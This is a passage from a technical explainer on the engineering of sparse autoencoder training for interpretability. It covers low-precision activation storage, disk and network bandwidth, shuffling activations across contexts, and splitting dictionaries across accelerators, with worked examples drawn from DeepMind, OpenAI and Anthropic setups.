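| float16 | 1,536 | 59% | 0.136 |
| bfloat16 | 1,536 | 56% | 0.136 |
| 8-bit, rescaled per coordinate | 772 | 53% | 0.136 |
| 8-bit, one scale per vector | 772 | 47% | 0.136 |
| 4-bit, rescaled per coordinate | 388 | 38% | 0.136 |
| 32-bit with a new seed | 3,072 | 23% | not compared |
| 4-bit, one scale per vector | 388 | 16% | 0.197 |

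SAE training amplifies tiny differences, especially those that enter early, so almost any change to the data produces a somewhat different dictionary. Rounding to float16 seems to lose about 40% of latents, but Yeung found that changing just one number in a million by the smallest step a 32-bit format allows lost 30%. It is therefore more useful to compare a format's effect on the dictionary with that of a new seed, and only the simplest 4-bit format in the table has a larger effect.

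That format fails because a few coordinates of the activation vector are much larger than the rest. With one scale per vector, those coordinates set the range, and 4 bits leave too few levels to distinguish the smaller ones. Subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before rounding solves the problem at almost no cost in space. (The rescaled formats in the table also apply a fixed rotation, which made no detectable difference at 4 bits.)

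Yeung's results support 16-bit storage, and probably 8-bit storage with rescaling, but the tests were small. The longest run covered 328 million tokens, counting repeats, and the larger of the two language models had 1.4 billion parameters. The results also changed with longer training. After ten times as many steps, SAEs with different seeds matched on 42% of latents, compared with 51% for float16 and 46% for rescaled 4-bit. With JumpReLU, DeepMind's sparsity rule, float16 and both rescaled formats matched on 25% to 26% of latents, hardly more than the 24% for a new seed, so the test can't rank these formats, though none did visible harm.

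How the scale is set matters as much as the number of bits. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that need activations from every layer at once. The library rounds activations to 8 bits with one scale per layer and then applies ordinary lossless compression, which makes the files up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The paper also reports a reduction from about 20 TB to about 4 TB for a run on 300 million tokens, a factor of about five, which is more than the stated maximum of 3.6. Yeung's 8-bit formats had errors of 3% or less, and rescaled 4-bit numbers had an error of about 10%. If the two papers measure error in the same way, using a single scale per layer wastes more than half of the 8 bits.

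Teams could also use the saved space to store activations for more tokens. Yeung compared 79 million tokens in rescaled 4-bit form with 20 million tokens in float16, which take up the same space. Both sets produced SAEs that agreed equally well with SAEs trained on 98 million tokens of 32-bit data. This fits the plateau that Koriagin and colleagues found.

### Reading from disk fast enough

Stored vectors are useful only if they reach the trainer in time. If a training step on B vectors takes t seconds, the trainer consumes data at a rate of

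$$r = \frac{B \times d \times b}{t}.$$

For DeepMind's 45-millisecond steps with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, this comes to

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 \times 4}{0.045} \approx 1.3 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes per second},$$

or 1.2 GiB/s, in line with the paper's figure of more than 1 GiB/s. At that speed, a trainer gets through 104 TiB in about a day. Narrower SAEs take less time per step and need an even higher rate. And if five trainers with different sparsity coefficients each read the same files separately, the disks have to deliver 6 GiB/s.

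The running example needs activations at a modest rate for its size. If 512 A100s ran at half their peak speed and computed every matrix product densely, each step would take about 1.35 seconds and consume 2 GiB of 32-bit vectors. The whole cluster would read about 1.5 GiB/s, only slightly more than DeepMind's eight TPUs needed for a dictionary with 1/128 as many latents. Sparse kernels would shorten the steps and so raise the required rate.

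Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind had hundreds of trainers to supply, so they placed servers between the trainers and the disks. They stored the activations as raw bytes in shards of 10 to 20 GiB, each large enough for about a million vectors from Gemma 2 9B. For each site and layer, they ran several servers in parallel and assigned each one a contiguous slice of the data, which spread the reading over several machines.

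Each server keeps a buffer of a fixed number of batches. All the trainers for that site request batches from the same servers, whatever their width or sparsity. As requests come in, each server reads new data from its slice and overwrites the oldest batches in its buffer. Ideally, it reads each vector from disk once and sends it to every trainer. Five trainers running at the same speed would then need 1.2 GiB/s from the disks instead of 6 GiB/s, although the network between servers and trainers would still carry 6 GiB/s.

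Trainers progress at different speeds because wider SAEs take longer per step and some jobs crash or lose their machines to other work. A trainer may fall so far behind that the server overwrites batches the trainer still needs. Each trainer therefore records which batches it has processed, and the server can loop through the data again to supply the missing ones.

As a result, the data and their order vary between trainers. This may partly explain differences between SAEs trained with low and high sparsity coefficients. Lieberum and colleagues judged the gain in efficiency well worth this drawback, and Yeung's experiments suggest that they lost little. When Yeung changed only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, 23% of latents matched, no more than when both changed. If SAE training is this sensitive, using the same data order would do little to make latents match across SAEs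 trained with different sparsity penalties.

The same arrangement works on a single rented machine. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM*, a blog post, describes training an SAE on 300 million GPT-2 small activations stored in Amazon S3. Several processes download the activations into a block of shared memory, from which the training process reads them. Downloads reached about 550 MB/s, roughly ten times faster than before. If the activations are stored as 32-bit values, they total 922 GB and take 28 minutes to download at that speed, nearly all of the 30 minutes in the title.

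Compressing activations reduces the bandwidth needed to read them, but Yeung found in tests on an A100 that this rarely helps training speed. Training at full speed on GPT-2 activations required 367 MB/s in 32-bit form and 48 MB/s in 4-bit form, yet the fastest 4-bit run was only 1.09 times as fast as the fastest 32-bit run. When the CPU decompressed the 4-bit numbers, training was slower than with uncompressed data. Compression helps speed only when storage can't deliver uncompressed data fast enough. The network drive in these tests delivered between 60 and 840 MB/s, and one 32-bit run that received 269 MB/s trained at 41% of full speed.

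### Running the language model during training

Unlike DeepMind, open-source libraries usually generate activations during training instead of storing them first. SAELens, a widely used library, does this by default. Its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, also describes a separate tool for saving activations in advance, which it recommends for experimenting with hyperparameters, though the files may take up too much disk space. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, left disk storage out of its library. According to the project page, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, this lets the library handle very large models and datasets but makes hyperparameter trials slower.

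A streaming trainer still needs some memory for activations. The language model processes whole passages, so its vectors come out in the order of the text, and neighboring ones resemble each other. SAELens therefore passes them through a rolling buffer:

1. The language model runs on batches of text until the buffer is full.
2. The library shuffles the buffer.
3. It passes half of the vectors to the trainer in batches and keeps the other half.
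4. The language model fills the empty half with new vectors, and the library shuffles everything again.

Because half of the old vectors remain at each refill, a batch can contain vectors from passages that the model processed at different times. How well this mixes the data depends on the buffer's size. One of the library's examples fills the buffer with 64 batches of 16 passages, each 256 tokens long, or 262,144 vectors. For Gemma 2 9B in 32-bit form, this buffer would need 3.5 GiB, one thirty-thousandth of the disk space that DeepMind used for a single site.

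The simplest setup puts the language model and the SAE on the same accelerator, as SAELens does in its template for custom training code. SAE training then pauses whenever the language model refills the buffer, and the two share memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 16-bit precision, and an SAE with 131,000 latents and d = 4,096 needs about 17 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state. An 80 GB accelerator can hold both, along with the buffer and the pre-activations.

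A team can also run the language model on separate devices from the trainer, so that both work at the same time. The team then has to match their speeds, and the links between them must carry as much data as the disks would have supplied. Two open-source libraries, SAELens and OpenMOSS's, wouldn't need a different trainer for this, because their trainers don't depend on where the data comes from. In SAELens, the data source can be any program that returns batches of vectors. *Train SAEs*, the guide to OpenMOSS's library, likewise passes the trainer an SAE and a stream of activations.

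Generating activations as fast as the trainers use them can take a lot of hardware. DeepMind's eight TPUs trained on 91,000 vectors per second. Running Gemma 2 9B fast enough to supply them would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 26 more TPUs of the same type and efficiency. Stopping the forward pass at a middle layer would cut this to about 13 TPUs.

The balance depends mainly on the width of the SAE. For a language model with P parameters, the 2P operations per token of the forward pass equal the 12dn of SAE training when

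$$n = \frac{P}{6d}.$$

Gemma 2 9B accounts for most of the compute when the autoencoder has fewer than about 420,000 latents, or fewer than half that number if the forward pass stops midway through the network.

The next table applies this to a typical sweep of five SAEs with the same width but different sparsity. The last column compares five separate streaming runs with a single forward pass whose output serves all five SAEs, either by being stored on disk or by being used to train them together. The first three rows use Gemma 2 9B, and the fourth is the running example with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

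| Latents | Forward pass, operations per token | SAE training, operations per token | Forward pass share of one run | Compute for five separate runs, relative to one shared pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 18 billion | 0.7 billion | 96% | 4.3 times |
| 131,072 | 18 billion | 5.6 billion | 76% | 2.6 times |
| 1.05 million | 18 billion | 45 billion | 29% | 1.3 times |
| 16.8 million | 16 billion | 825 billion | 2% | 1.02 times |

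DeepMind trained most of its SAEs at widths in the first two rows, where repeating the forward pass would have multiplied the compute needed for every sweep. Storing activations saves almost no compute for a dictionary as wide as OpenAI's largest, at least with a language model this small. But if the model had 100 billion active parameters and the same d, the forward pass would take 200 billion operations per token, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the share for its GPT-4 run is unknown.

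Replaying a stored pool saves compute as well as space, because the language model only has to produce the pool once. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio between the compute for streaming new vectors throughout and the compute for replaying a pool of U vectors over a budget of T tokens:

$$\frac{T\,(C_{gen} + C_{SAE})}{U\,C_{gen} + T\,C_{SAE}},$$

where $C_{gen}$ and $C_{SAE}$ are the costs per token of producing a vector and of training on it. With their recommended pools for Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, streaming takes about 16 times as much compute as replay for 16,000 latents and 2.7 times as much for 128,000. Both ratios are well below the corresponding savings in storage, which are 64-fold and 8-fold, because replay doesn't reduce the work of training the SAE.

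Storing activations affects training time as well as compute. Draye and colleagues compared training on stored activations with training on activations computed on the fly. Reading stored vectors was the fastest way to supply the trainer, but writing them delayed the start, so storage saved time only if the vectors were reused enough. Splitting the writing among several machines reduced the number of reuses needed. A team that expects to train only one SAE on each layer has little reason to write the vectors to disk, unless it plans to replay them.

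## Shuffling activations across contexts

Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activation vectors might come from only four passages of 1,024 tokens each. Teams therefore mix vectors from many passages before training, which is easy for a few gigabytes of data and hard for hundreds of terabytes. Some shuffle the whole dataset, while others mix only passages that the language model processed at about the same time. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how much this choice matters.

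### Why neighboring tokens waste part of a batch

A language model's context is the passage it processes at one time. Tokens in the same context share a topic and a language, words often repeat, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two activation vectors from a French rental contract will probably both contain directions for French and for contracts, so the SAE learns less from the second vector than it would from one taken from an unrelated text.

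Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, so the loss of information shows up as extra noise in that average. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their correction for it, the design effect, applies here too. Suppose a batch of B tokens consists of whole contexts of m tokens each. If two tokens from the same context have an average correlation of ρ, and tokens from different contexts have none, the variance of the average is

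$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where σ² is the variance for a single token. The batch is then as informative as a smaller batch of independent tokens:

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The effective batch size equals the number of tokens when ρ = 0 and falls to the number of contexts when ρ = 1, because the tokens in each context are then copies of one another.

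Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran their language models on contexts of only 64 tokens and used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments. If each batch contained 2,048 whole contexts and ρ were 0.1, the denominator would be 1 + 63 × 0.1 = 7.3 and the effective batch about 18,000. The value 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed ρ | Effective batch, 2,048 contexts of 64 tokens | Effective batch, 64 contexts of 2,048 tokens |
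|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 123,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.1 | 18,000 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 130 |

Long contexts probably have a lower average correlation than short ones, because tokens a thousand positions apart have less in common than neighbors. The gap between the two columns is therefore probably smaller in practice than in any single row.

A single ρ also obscures large differences between latents, because the relevant correlation is between gradients and each latent has its own ρ. A latent for one common word fires at scattered positions in many texts, so its ρ is low, whereas a latent for French fires throughout some contexts and never in others, so its ρ is close to one.

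Besides producing noisy gradients, latents of the second kind can be mistaken for dead ones. A latent might fire on every token of one passage in 20,000, with passages of 1,000 tokens. In fully shuffled data, it fires about 500 times in every 10 million tokens. In unshuffled data, 10 million tokens contain only 10,000 passages, and there is a 61% chance that the latent fires on none of them. By the usual 10-million-token rule, the trainer would then count a working latent as dead, and any method for reviving dead latents would start to alter it. Mixing nearby passages doesn't help, since the same 10 million tokens still come from about 10,000 passages. Very wide dictionaries are built in large part to capture latents like this one, so they may benefit most from a complete shuffle.

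### Shuffling a dataset that does not fit in memory

When activations are stored on hard drives, it makes more sense to shuffle the files once and then read them sequentially than to leave the vectors in order and read them from random places on disk. Guide Labs' *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises* describes a random-access loader, built for the company's own model training, that samples without replacement from the entire dataset. A trainer at DeepMind used 91,000 vectors per second. Reading that many at random would take about 600 hard drives, since each can do perhaps 150 random reads per second. Reading the same vectors in order takes six or seven drives.

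The obvious way to shuffle them is to divide the output among many jobs. Suppose the dataset is 100 TB and each job has 100 GB of memory for data. A thousand jobs agree on a random assignment of vectors to jobs. Each one reads the whole dataset, keeps the thousandth that belongs to it, shuffles that share in memory and writes it out. The method is correct but reads 1,000 × 100 TB, or 100 PB, to produce 100 TB of output. For a dataset of size D and memory M per job, the total is

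$$\frac{D^2}{M},$$

so doubling the dataset quadruples the reading. Even if all thousand jobs ran at once and each read 1 GB per second, they would need 28 hours, and the storage system would have to deliver a terabyte per second throughout.

A multi-pass shuffle avoids nearly all of this work:

1. Each job reads a different part of the dataset once and appends every vector to one of 1,000 piles on disk, chosen at random.
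2. Each job then loads one whole pile, shuffles it in memory and writes it out.

The two passes together read 200 TB, one five-hundredth as much as the first method, and also write 200 TB. At the same speed per job, the reading takes a little over three minutes. The shuffle is perfectly uniform, meaning every final order is equally likely, because neither step depends on where a vector started. The piles are also almost equal in size, so a job needs very little spare memory. With vectors of 4,096 numbers at 4 bytes each, a pile holds about 6.1 million vectors, give or take 2,500.

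The number of piles that a job can write to at once sets the limit. Each open pile needs its own memory buffer, or the job ends up making many tiny writes. If a job can handle F piles, one scattering pass is enough for a dataset of size M × F. For a larger one, the team scatters each pile again into smaller piles, and p scattering passes can deal with

$$M \times F^{\,p}.$$

With 100 GB of memory and 1,000 piles, one pass is enough to shuffle 100 TB, and two passes are enough for 100 PB. Each extra pass reads and writes the whole dataset again.

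Anthropic started with the first method but had to replace it, as its engineers described in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to a summary of the post in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the dataset held 100 TB of activations. Reading all of it for each chunk of output became a bottleneck lasting several days, so the engineers moved to a multi-pass shuffle distributed over many machines. (The 100 GB per job in the example above is only for illustration.) Anthropic was still shuffling its data in January 2025, when a training recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread specified a dataset with shuffled rows.

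Datasets of this size are no longer unusual. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. With 100 GB per job, the first method would read 11,000 TB to shuffle them, and the multi-pass method would read 66 TB. The running example's 40 billion vectors take up about 655 TB, and the first method would read 4.3 million TB to shuffle them. With 1,000 piles, the multi-pass method would need a second scattering pass for a dataset of that size, so it would read the data three times, or about 2,000 TB.

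A team can save a pass over the data by having the machines that run the language model write the vectors straight into random piles. Those machines have to write the vectors somewhere anyway, so the shuffle adds only one read and write of the data.

### Mixing only nearby contexts

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind shuffled their activations less thoroughly, in buckets of about a million vectors, so a vector could move only within its own bucket. They speculated that a perfect shuffle would not significantly improve the results, but said they had not checked this systematically and invited others to look into it.

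DeepMind doesn't explain why it limited each bucket to a million vectors, but the size is convenient because a bucket fits easily in one machine's memory and is about as large as one of DeepMind's storage files. A machine could collect that many vectors, shuffle them and write them out as one file, with no extra disk traffic. A complete shuffle would have required reading and rewriting about 20 PiB at least once more.

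The design effect gives some support to DeepMind's guess. In a mixed batch, (m − 1) becomes the average number of other tokens in the batch that come from the same context. If DeepMind's training contexts were 1,024 tokens long, as in its evaluations, a bucket held about 1,000 contexts, and each token in a batch of 4,096 would share its context with about four others. At ρ = 0.1 the effective batch is about 2,900, compared with 40 for vectors in their original order and 4,096 for a perfect shuffle. At ρ = 0.01 it is 3,900. Bucketing therefore gives a single batch most of the benefit of a perfect shuffle.

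Shuffling within a bucket helps less over many batches, because one bucket lasts for 244 batches, all drawn from the same thousand contexts. The average gradient over those 244 steps is about as noisy as it would be with no shuffling, whereas after a complete shuffle the same steps would draw on as many as a million contexts. How much this hurts training depends on how far the weights move in 244 steps, and therefore on the learning rate. DeepMind's setup reduced the problem by having several servers supply each trainer from different parts of the dataset, so that batches from different buckets could alternate.

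DeepMind trained more than 2,000 SAEs on bucketed data. Guide Labs instead recommends shuffling the whole dataset uniformly, and warns that shuffling within shards can make convergence chaotic and cause major problems in long runs. Its advice comes from loading data for a different kind of model, so given DeepMind's experience, the warning is weak evidence against shuffling within shards for SAEs.

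A streaming trainer has no stored dataset to shuffle, so it must rely on its buffer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. To mix their data, they kept at most 512 randomly chosen tokens from each sequence and put them in a buffer with room for 163,840 tokens. They drew each micro-batch of 8,192 tokens from the buffer at random without replacement, then refilled the buffer with new activations from the language model.

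Each draw removes 5% of the buffer, so a token stays in the buffer for about 20 draws on average, and the tokens of one sequence spread out over that period. An optimizer step consists of four micro-batches, or 32,768 tokens. If sequences supply the full 512 tokens, each token shares the step with about 49 others from its own sequence. At ρ = 0.1, the effective batch size is about 5,500, compared with about 630 without the buffer.

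A larger buffer would mix better, but buffers for this type of dictionary take a lot of memory. Each token requires the input and output of the MLP (the feed-forward block) in all 36 layers, or 72 vectors instead of one. At 16 bits per number, 163,840 tokens take up 90 GiB, and a bucket of a million tokens would take about 550 GiB. McDougall and colleagues at DeepMind ran into the same growth when they trained multi-layer dictionaries for Gemma Scope 2, where the size of an input batch is proportional to the number of layers.

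Mixing also matters for the cross-layer version of BatchTopK that Zhuo and colleagues used as a baseline. This sparsity rule limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so whether a latent stays active for one token depends on which other tokens are present. Zhuo and colleagues note that the method relies on large, randomly mixed batches. After training, they replaced the shared limit with a fixed threshold for each latent, estimated from training batches. Latents fire in bursts, and the buffer evidently did not spread these out enough, so the estimates came from the batches in which each latent was most active and the thresholds were too high. As a result, the dictionary activated about 289 latents per token instead of 360, and its FVU rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

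### The dispute over short blocks

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper, and a researcher at Apollo Research have debated whether shuffling is necessary in settings like OpenAI's. The Apollo researcher thought that with batches so large, 2,048 blocks of 64 consecutive tokens should be nearly as efficient as 131,072 tokens drawn at random from a very large dataset, and that even 64 blocks of 2,048 tokens might do about as well. Gao was 80% confident, based on preliminary experiments and intuition, that the 64-token blocks would be substantially less efficient, even with hyperparameters tuned separately for each case. The debate was about speed, and Gao expected a well-tuned run without shuffling to reach the same result eventually.

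The disagreement depends largely on whether a batch of 131,072 is already bigger than training can use. If it is, the extra noise from correlated tokens does little harm, because the noise was already too small to matter. Gao answered that training curves plotted against the number of tokens look much the same for batches of 4,096 and 131,072. In that case the larger batch still makes full use of every independent token, and any independent tokens lost to correlation have to be made up by training on more tokens. At ρ = 0.1 an unshuffled run would need 7.3 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, so 40 billion unshuffled tokens would be equivalent to about 5.5 billion shuffled ones.

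Gao and colleagues found, however, that batch size hardly affects the loss at convergence but substantially affects the best loss for a given amount of compute. A run that stops before convergence, as the one with 16 million latents did, may therefore already be wasting part of each large batch. The penalty for correlated tokens would then be smaller than the full factor of 7.3.

Without that help, the Apollo researcher's position holds only if the correlation is very low. For 64-token blocks to require at most 10% more tokens than independent samples, ρ must be below 0.0016. That seems implausible for vectors that all encode the language and subject of the same passage, though it might hold for latents that respond to single words. The researcher conceded that tokens in one context may share more than the researcher had assumed, and expected the shared part to grow with the size of the language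 model, which would make shuffling more valuable for GPT-4 than for GPT-2 small.

They suggested estimating the overlap by comparing the cosine similarity of activations within a context to that of activations from different contexts. This would take little compute and would replace the assumed 0.1 with a measured estimate. But it would only be a proxy, because two similar activations can produce quite different gradients once the SAE has learned to reconstruct what they have in common. A direct test would train SAEs on the same vectors in two different orders, tune the learning rate separately for each order, and compare the errors after equal numbers of tokens.

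### OpenAI's 64-token contexts

Short contexts reduce the correlation between activations in a batch. For a given batch size, 64-token contexts supply 32 times as many separate passages as 2,048-token contexts. Over 40 billion tokens, that makes 625 million passages instead of about 20 million, so rare subjects are more likely to appear.

The drawback of 64-token contexts is that the SAE never trains on activations from long texts. At most 63 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, precede any token in the training data. The SAE therefore has no examples from which to learn a latent for a contradiction with something several pages earlier, or for a function defined at the top of a long file. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that 64 tokens may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

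Short contexts also make reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues found that tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct, probably because the residual stream holds more features by then. Lieberum and colleagues measured the same effect over 1,024 positions with SAEs of 131,000 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after 100 tokens for attention outputs, while for MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. In the residual stream, where OpenAI trained its SAEs, the error kept rising and leveled off more gradually. An error averaged over 64-token contexts therefore probably understates the same SAE's error on ordinary documents.

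In most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual-stream vector at the first token of a context is more than ten times as long as the vectors at other positions, because attention heads attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. Squared error grows with the square of the length, so without any correction these vectors would account for over 60% of the total squared length in data from 64-token contexts, compared with about 5% for contexts of 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled every input to length one, and they believe a main effect of this was to make first positions count for less. Other teams removed these tokens. DeepMind left out the special marker that opens a sequence, and Zhuo and colleagues discarded any token whose vector was more than 20 times the average length in at least one layer. Nearly all the tokens Zhuo and colleagues discarded were first tokens.

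Some latents also track token position. In various GPT-2 small SAEs that Gao and colleagues inspected, the two most frequently active latents always did. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly toward the end of the context. The other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly toward the beginning, excluding the first token. The third most frequently active latent fired on the first token itself. Training never went past position 64, so it did not constrain how the first two latents behave at position 1,000.

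OpenAI does not explain why it chose 64 tokens, but limited memory for shuffling is unlikely to be the reason. In the running example, a buffer of 32 batches would hold 4.2 million vectors, or 64 GiB at 32 bits per number, and a cluster with hundreds of accelerators has far more main memory than that. If the buffer were filled with 2,048-token contexts, each batch would contain about 64 tokens from each context, the same as with OpenAI's short contexts, but would also expose the SAE to features that depend on long texts.

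Discarding tokens would have been a solution that required much more computation. Running the language model on 2,048 tokens and keeping only 64 would multiply the computation needed to produce each kept vector by 32. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 512 billion operations per vector, on top of the 825 billion needed to train 16 million latents on it. A model the size of GPT-4 would require even more.

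## Splitting the dictionary across accelerators

Training a dictionary with millions of latents usually takes several accelerators. A team can divide the latents among them (tensor sharding), divide the batch (data parallelism), or do both. The choice depends mainly on how much data the accelerators must exchange at each step.

### How far one accelerator goes

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* measured the memory needed to train SAEs of different widths on a single 80 GB NVIDIA H100. The activation vectors came from Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304), in batches of 4,096. An SAE with 262,144 latents took 49.57 GiB in 32-bit precision. Weights, gradients and Adam's moments account for 18 GiB of that. The rest is probably mostly pre-activations and other arrays that hold one number per latent for every token. Each of these arrays takes 4 GiB.

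Recomputing these arrays in blocks instead of storing them whole allowed 524,288 latents to fit in 56.32 GiB. At 1,048,576 latents, the weights, gradients and moments alone would need 72 GiB, and a 32-bit run no longer fit. Storing the weights in 16 bits and the moments in 8 bits reduced the total to about 45.5 GiB.

A million latents can therefore fit on one accelerator, but training them there is slow. Each step of 4,096 vectors took about 0.8 seconds, so training on DeepMind's budget of 16 billion tokens would take about five weeks. The running example has 16 times as many latents and vectors almost twice as long, so it would not fit in one accelerator's memory and would also train too slowly.

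### One training step with the latents divided

Suppose G devices each hold n/G latents, with the matching encoder rows and decoder columns. A training step on a batch of B vectors then goes as follows:

1. Every device receives the whole batch and multiplies it by its own encoder rows, which gives B × n/G pre-activations.
2. Each device applies the sparsity rule to its own latents. (TopK needs an exchange at this point.)
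3. Each device multiplies its surviving latents by its own decoder columns, which gives a partial reconstruction of B × d numbers.
4. An all-reduce adds up the partial reconstructions, so every device ends with the complete $\hat{x}$ for every token.
5. Each device computes the error and, from it, the gradients for its own rows and columns.
6. Each device updates its own slice with Adam.

Steps 5 and 6 need almost no communication, because the gradient for a latent depends on the input vectors, the reconstruction error and that latent's own weights, all of which are already on the device. An SAE has no trainable layers before its encoder, so it doesn't need the second all-reduce that a transformer's feed-forward block needs at this stage to pass a gradient back to earlier layers.

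A few features of the published recipes add traffic. If the SAE subtracts a trained bias from its input, the devices must combine their gradients for that bias, but this takes only d numbers if each device first sums over the batch. OpenAI's auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to predict the remaining error, decodes a second set of latents, so it needs a second all-reduce as large as the one in step 4. Rescaling the decoder columns to length one after every update, as OpenAI and DeepMind both do, adds no traffic because each column is stored whole on one device.

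### How much data the devices exchange

With the latents divided, the devices sum an array of Bd numbers at each step. Under data parallelism, they sum the gradients of both matrices, or 2dn numbers. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{2dn}{Bd} = \frac{2n}{B}.$$

The length of the activation vector cancels out, so only the number of latents and the batch size matter. Slicing moves less data whenever n is more than half of B, which is true of nearly every SAE in use. These are the sizes for three published or typical settings, at 4 bytes per number:

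| SAE | Batch | Sum of reconstructions | Sum of gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 16.8 million latents | 131,072 | 2 GiB | 512 GiB | 256 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 latents | 4,096 | 56 MiB | 3.5 GiB | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 latents | 4,096 | 56 MiB | 448 MiB | 8 |

In a standard all-reduce, each device sends slightly less than twice the size of the array. If every device in the running example could send 100 GB per second, summing the reconstructions would take about 43 milliseconds. That adds 3% to the 1.35 seconds that the dense arithmetic takes on 512 A100s. Summing the gradients would take 11 seconds, even if each device had room for a full copy of the dictionary.

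If sparse kernels cut the arithmetic by the theoretical factor of six, exchanging reconstructions would take about a fifth as long as the arithmetic. Network speed therefore matters more as kernels get faster.

Larger batches reduce traffic per token under data parallelism, which moves 2dn/B numbers per token, but not under slicing, which moves d numbers per token at any batch size. Larger batches also spread the fixed delay of starting each exchange over more tokens. Gao and colleagues call large batches very important for keeping down the overhead of parallel training.

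### DeepMind's rule for choosing a split

DeepMind sliced the dictionary as much as possible for SAEs wider than 16,384 latents. For those with 16,384, it used as much data parallelism as possible, although by this arithmetic slicing was the better choice for them too. Data parallelism meant exchanging eight times as much data between chips.

Lieberum and colleagues attribute the exception to the time taken by host-to-device transfer, which copies activation vectors from a host machine's main memory to its accelerators. Slicing the latents across eight devices requires copying the whole batch to each device, while data parallelism requires copying only an eighth of it to each. A narrow SAE updates so quickly that copying the whole batch to every device takes longer than the update.

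This example shows how the two overheads trade off. It starts from DeepMind's 45-millisecond step for 131,072 latents on eight TPUv3 chips. The arithmetic for 16,384 latents should take an eighth as long. The example assumes that each chip receives 3 GB per second from its host and sends 100 GB per second to other chips, that copying the next batch overlaps with the current update, and that exchanges between chips overlap with nothing. DeepMind has not published these link speeds, so the times below are only illustrative. They are in milliseconds, for 32-bit vectors from Gemma 2 9B.

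| Copies of the dictionary × slices per copy | Copying the inputs | Update, 16,384 latents | Full step, 16,384 latents | Full step, 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 45 |
| 2 × 4 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 54 |
| 4 × 2 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 72 |
| 8 × 1 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 110 |

Full slicing is clearly best for the wider SAE, because the inputs arrive long before the chips finish the previous update. For the narrower SAE, full data parallelism is better than full slicing, but a mixture of the two is best. This agrees with the advice of Lieberum and colleagues to choose the smallest data split for which the host-to-device transfer takes slightly less time than the update. In the example, that means four copies of two slices each.

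DeepMind's advice is more precise than the two settings the team describes using. Full data parallelism may have been the right choice at 16,384 latents given the team's actual link speeds, or the team may have found one simple setting good enough for hundreds of small runs.

Ignoring the traffic between devices, the rule also has a simple formula. Let N be the total number of devices, F the operations per second that each one achieves, r the bytes per second that each one receives from its host, and R the number of copies of the dictionary. With 4-byte numbers, copying takes 4Bd/(Rr) seconds and the arithmetic takes 12dnB/(NF), so the copying stays hidden when

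$$R \ge \frac{NF}{3nr}.$$

Neither the batch size nor d appears in the formula, so a wider dictionary can make up for a slow host link, but a larger batch can't. For 16,384 latents under the assumptions above, the right-hand side is 3.4, which again suggests using four copies. In the running example with 512 A100s, one copy is enough if each device receives at least 1.6 GB per second. If sparse kernels made the arithmetic six times faster, each device would need 9.5 GB per second. Links between accelerators are usually much faster than links to the host, so a team could also send each device a different part of the batch and have the devices exchange the parts by all-gather.

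Slicing has two further advantages for wide SAEs. The first is that it requires fewer memory transfers for the same amount of arithmetic, a benefit of larger batches that Lieberum and colleagues point out. A TPU keeps its weights in a large main memory and must copy them into a small, fast memory before it can multiply with them. If eight chips split a batch of 4,096, each chip uses the weights it reads on only 512 vectors, whereas with slicing it uses them on all 4,096.

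Splitting the dictionary also lets it exceed one chip's memory. With d = 3,584, a million latents need 112 GiB for weights, gradients and moments. DeepMind trained some of its widest SAEs on TPUv5p chips, in groups of 4 or 16. Each chip has about 95 GB of memory, too little for a full copy, but a quarter of the dictionary takes only 28 GiB.

Communication between chips probably explains little of why DeepMind's 45-millisecond step reached only 50.8% of peak speed. At the speed assumed above, summing the reconstructions takes about 1 millisecond. Under full data parallelism, summing the gradients would take 66 milliseconds, longer than the entire step.

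### OpenAI's 512 slices

With OpenAI's 512 slices, each slice of the running example has 32,768 latents, and its weights, gradients and moments take up 4 GiB. The smoothed copy of the weights adds 1 GiB. The pre-activations add 8 GiB if a single copy of the dictionary processes the whole batch, or less if several copies split the batch.

That leaves most of an 80 GB accelerator empty, so memory is unlikely to be the reason for such thin slices, unless GPT-4's activation vectors are much longer than the 4,096 numbers assumed here. The systems appendix of OpenAI's paper doesn't explain the number. The traffic between devices offers one possible reason. With 512 devices in total, a team could arrange them in several ways:

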